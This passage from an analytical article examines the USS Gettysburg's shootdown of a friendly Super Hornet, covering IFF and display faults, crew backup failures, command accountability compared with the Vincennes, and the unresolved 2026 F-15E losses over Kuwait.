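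Press accounts of the redacted report include little of what the crew told Hodges before he fired. The investigators concluded that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team was unable to help him regain it. Eyer claims that two people on the cruiser correctly identified the jet as friendly. In his account, one operator received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the radar coverage was cut back. Another recognized the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. If Eyer is right, Hodges, like Captain Rogers on the Vincennes, lacked information that members of his own crew had.

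The public findings contain less about displays, and none of the criticism of screen layout that Fogarty and Admiral Crowe made in 1988. But some of the IFF faults were in effect display faults, because the consoles showed old replies or left out Mode 5 replies, and the watch could not tell an aircraft that was not replying from a broken system.

### The minute between the launches

The crew of the other Super Hornet saw the tanker explode a short while after it had refueled them. Then they saw another missile leave the Gettysburg and correct its course toward them. The pilot lit the afterburners and told the weapon systems officer to wait one more second before ejecting. They watched the missile's motor burn out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet.

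Accounts differ on why the missile missed. AP reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, while The Washington Times reports that it deactivated. The aircrew told investigators that it flew past and exploded in the water. These accounts are compatible because the aircrew could not have seen whether anyone on the cruiser sent the missile a command. If someone did, the Gettysburg's crew had begun to realize their mistake within about a minute.

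Others in the strike group also had signs of the mistake. At 11:25 p.m. a lawyer on the group's staff noticed "blue tracks," the marking for friendly aircraft, on a contact the Gettysburg had treated as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who monitored the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have prevented the shot at the second Super Hornet. Under command by negation, he had the authority to override the cruiser, but only about a minute separated the two launches. In that time, he or his staff would have had to understand the warning, decide it was true and get an order through to a ship whose crew missed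 or ignored other calls to cease fire.

An order later in the five minutes could not have prevented that launch, but it could still have protected another friendly aircraft, which the Gettysburg had also targeted and did not fire on. The published accounts do not include the crew's reason for not firing.

### Training and judgment

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three contributing causes: too little joint training, a lack of cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a superior or colleague is about to make a mistake.

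The Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A strike group official told investigators that a joint exercise at sea had lasted only two days, which left no time to find out what did not work and try something else. The cruiser's crew therefore had little experience of how the Truman's jets returned from a mission or how the carrier's staff communicated under attack.

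Investigators believed that this mattered more than any lack of data. They wrote that watchstanders across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident." Eyer says a woman on the carrier announced on the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly but did not persist enough for anyone to act on it. The "possible COMAIR" warning on the Vincennes had also gone unheeded. Eyer's example is unconfirmed, but the official finding shows that a failure to challenge mistakes was again among the causes.

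The equipment failures complicate the emphasis on crew practice, because a sailor who does not know that IFF is broken will see little reason to challenge a colleague who trusts it. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that the ship was not tracking aircraft properly because of faulty equipment and might misidentify them, and that its watchstanders were not adequately trained. On that view, the unreliable equipment required more skill than usual from an undertrained crew. Investigators also considered fatigue and other physical and psychological factors, which may have reduced the crew's ability to understand what was happening.

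The investigators were harsher on Hodges than the 1988 reviewers had been on Rogers. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and judged it against all the information available to him, whereas Rogers's reviewers had judged him mainly by what his crew told him. Under the stricter standard, a captain is responsible for information that his crew has but fails to give him. The investigators accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained Hodges, but they thought he had been able to understand and reduce the risks from the ship's faulty equipment and inexperienced watch.

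Hodges handed over command on January 30, 2025. Marine Corps Times states that he "was relieved," but the Navy uses that phrase for both ordinary changes of command and dismissals. The Washington Times describes the change as the end of a standard two-year tour, which fits the Navy's statement that he took command in February 2023. The public version of the report omits any punishments. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and lack of proficiency.

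### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, and all six crew members survived. Early reports said a Patriot battery might have shot them down, while the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have been involved. No official finding on the cause appears to be public.

The incident cannot support any conclusion about automation until investigators establish who fired and why. If a Patriot battery fired, they would need to determine how its computer classified the jets, which mode the crew had selected and what the operators could check. If a fighter pilot fired, Patriot's software might have had no part in the losses, although the pilot could have received a wrong identification from ground controllers or a shared air picture.

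The title of New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* is stronger than the evidence allows. The article itself leaves open whether the fault lay with the jets' IFF or with the people or software receiving the replies. If IFF was involved at all, the number of aircraft is weak evidence for a common cause, such as wrong codes for the whole flight or a fault in the receiving equipment, because three transponders are unlikely to fail independently at about the same time.

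The magazine also argues that militaries have usually moved quickly to identify the problem after such failures. They have often been slow to tell the public, as the Navy was about the Gettysburg and Central Command was about the F/A-18 lost in 2003. The lack of a public finding on Kuwait is not unusual, but without one it is publicly unclear whether faulty IFF, poor sharing of tracks, confusing displays or weak crew practice contributed to the losses.
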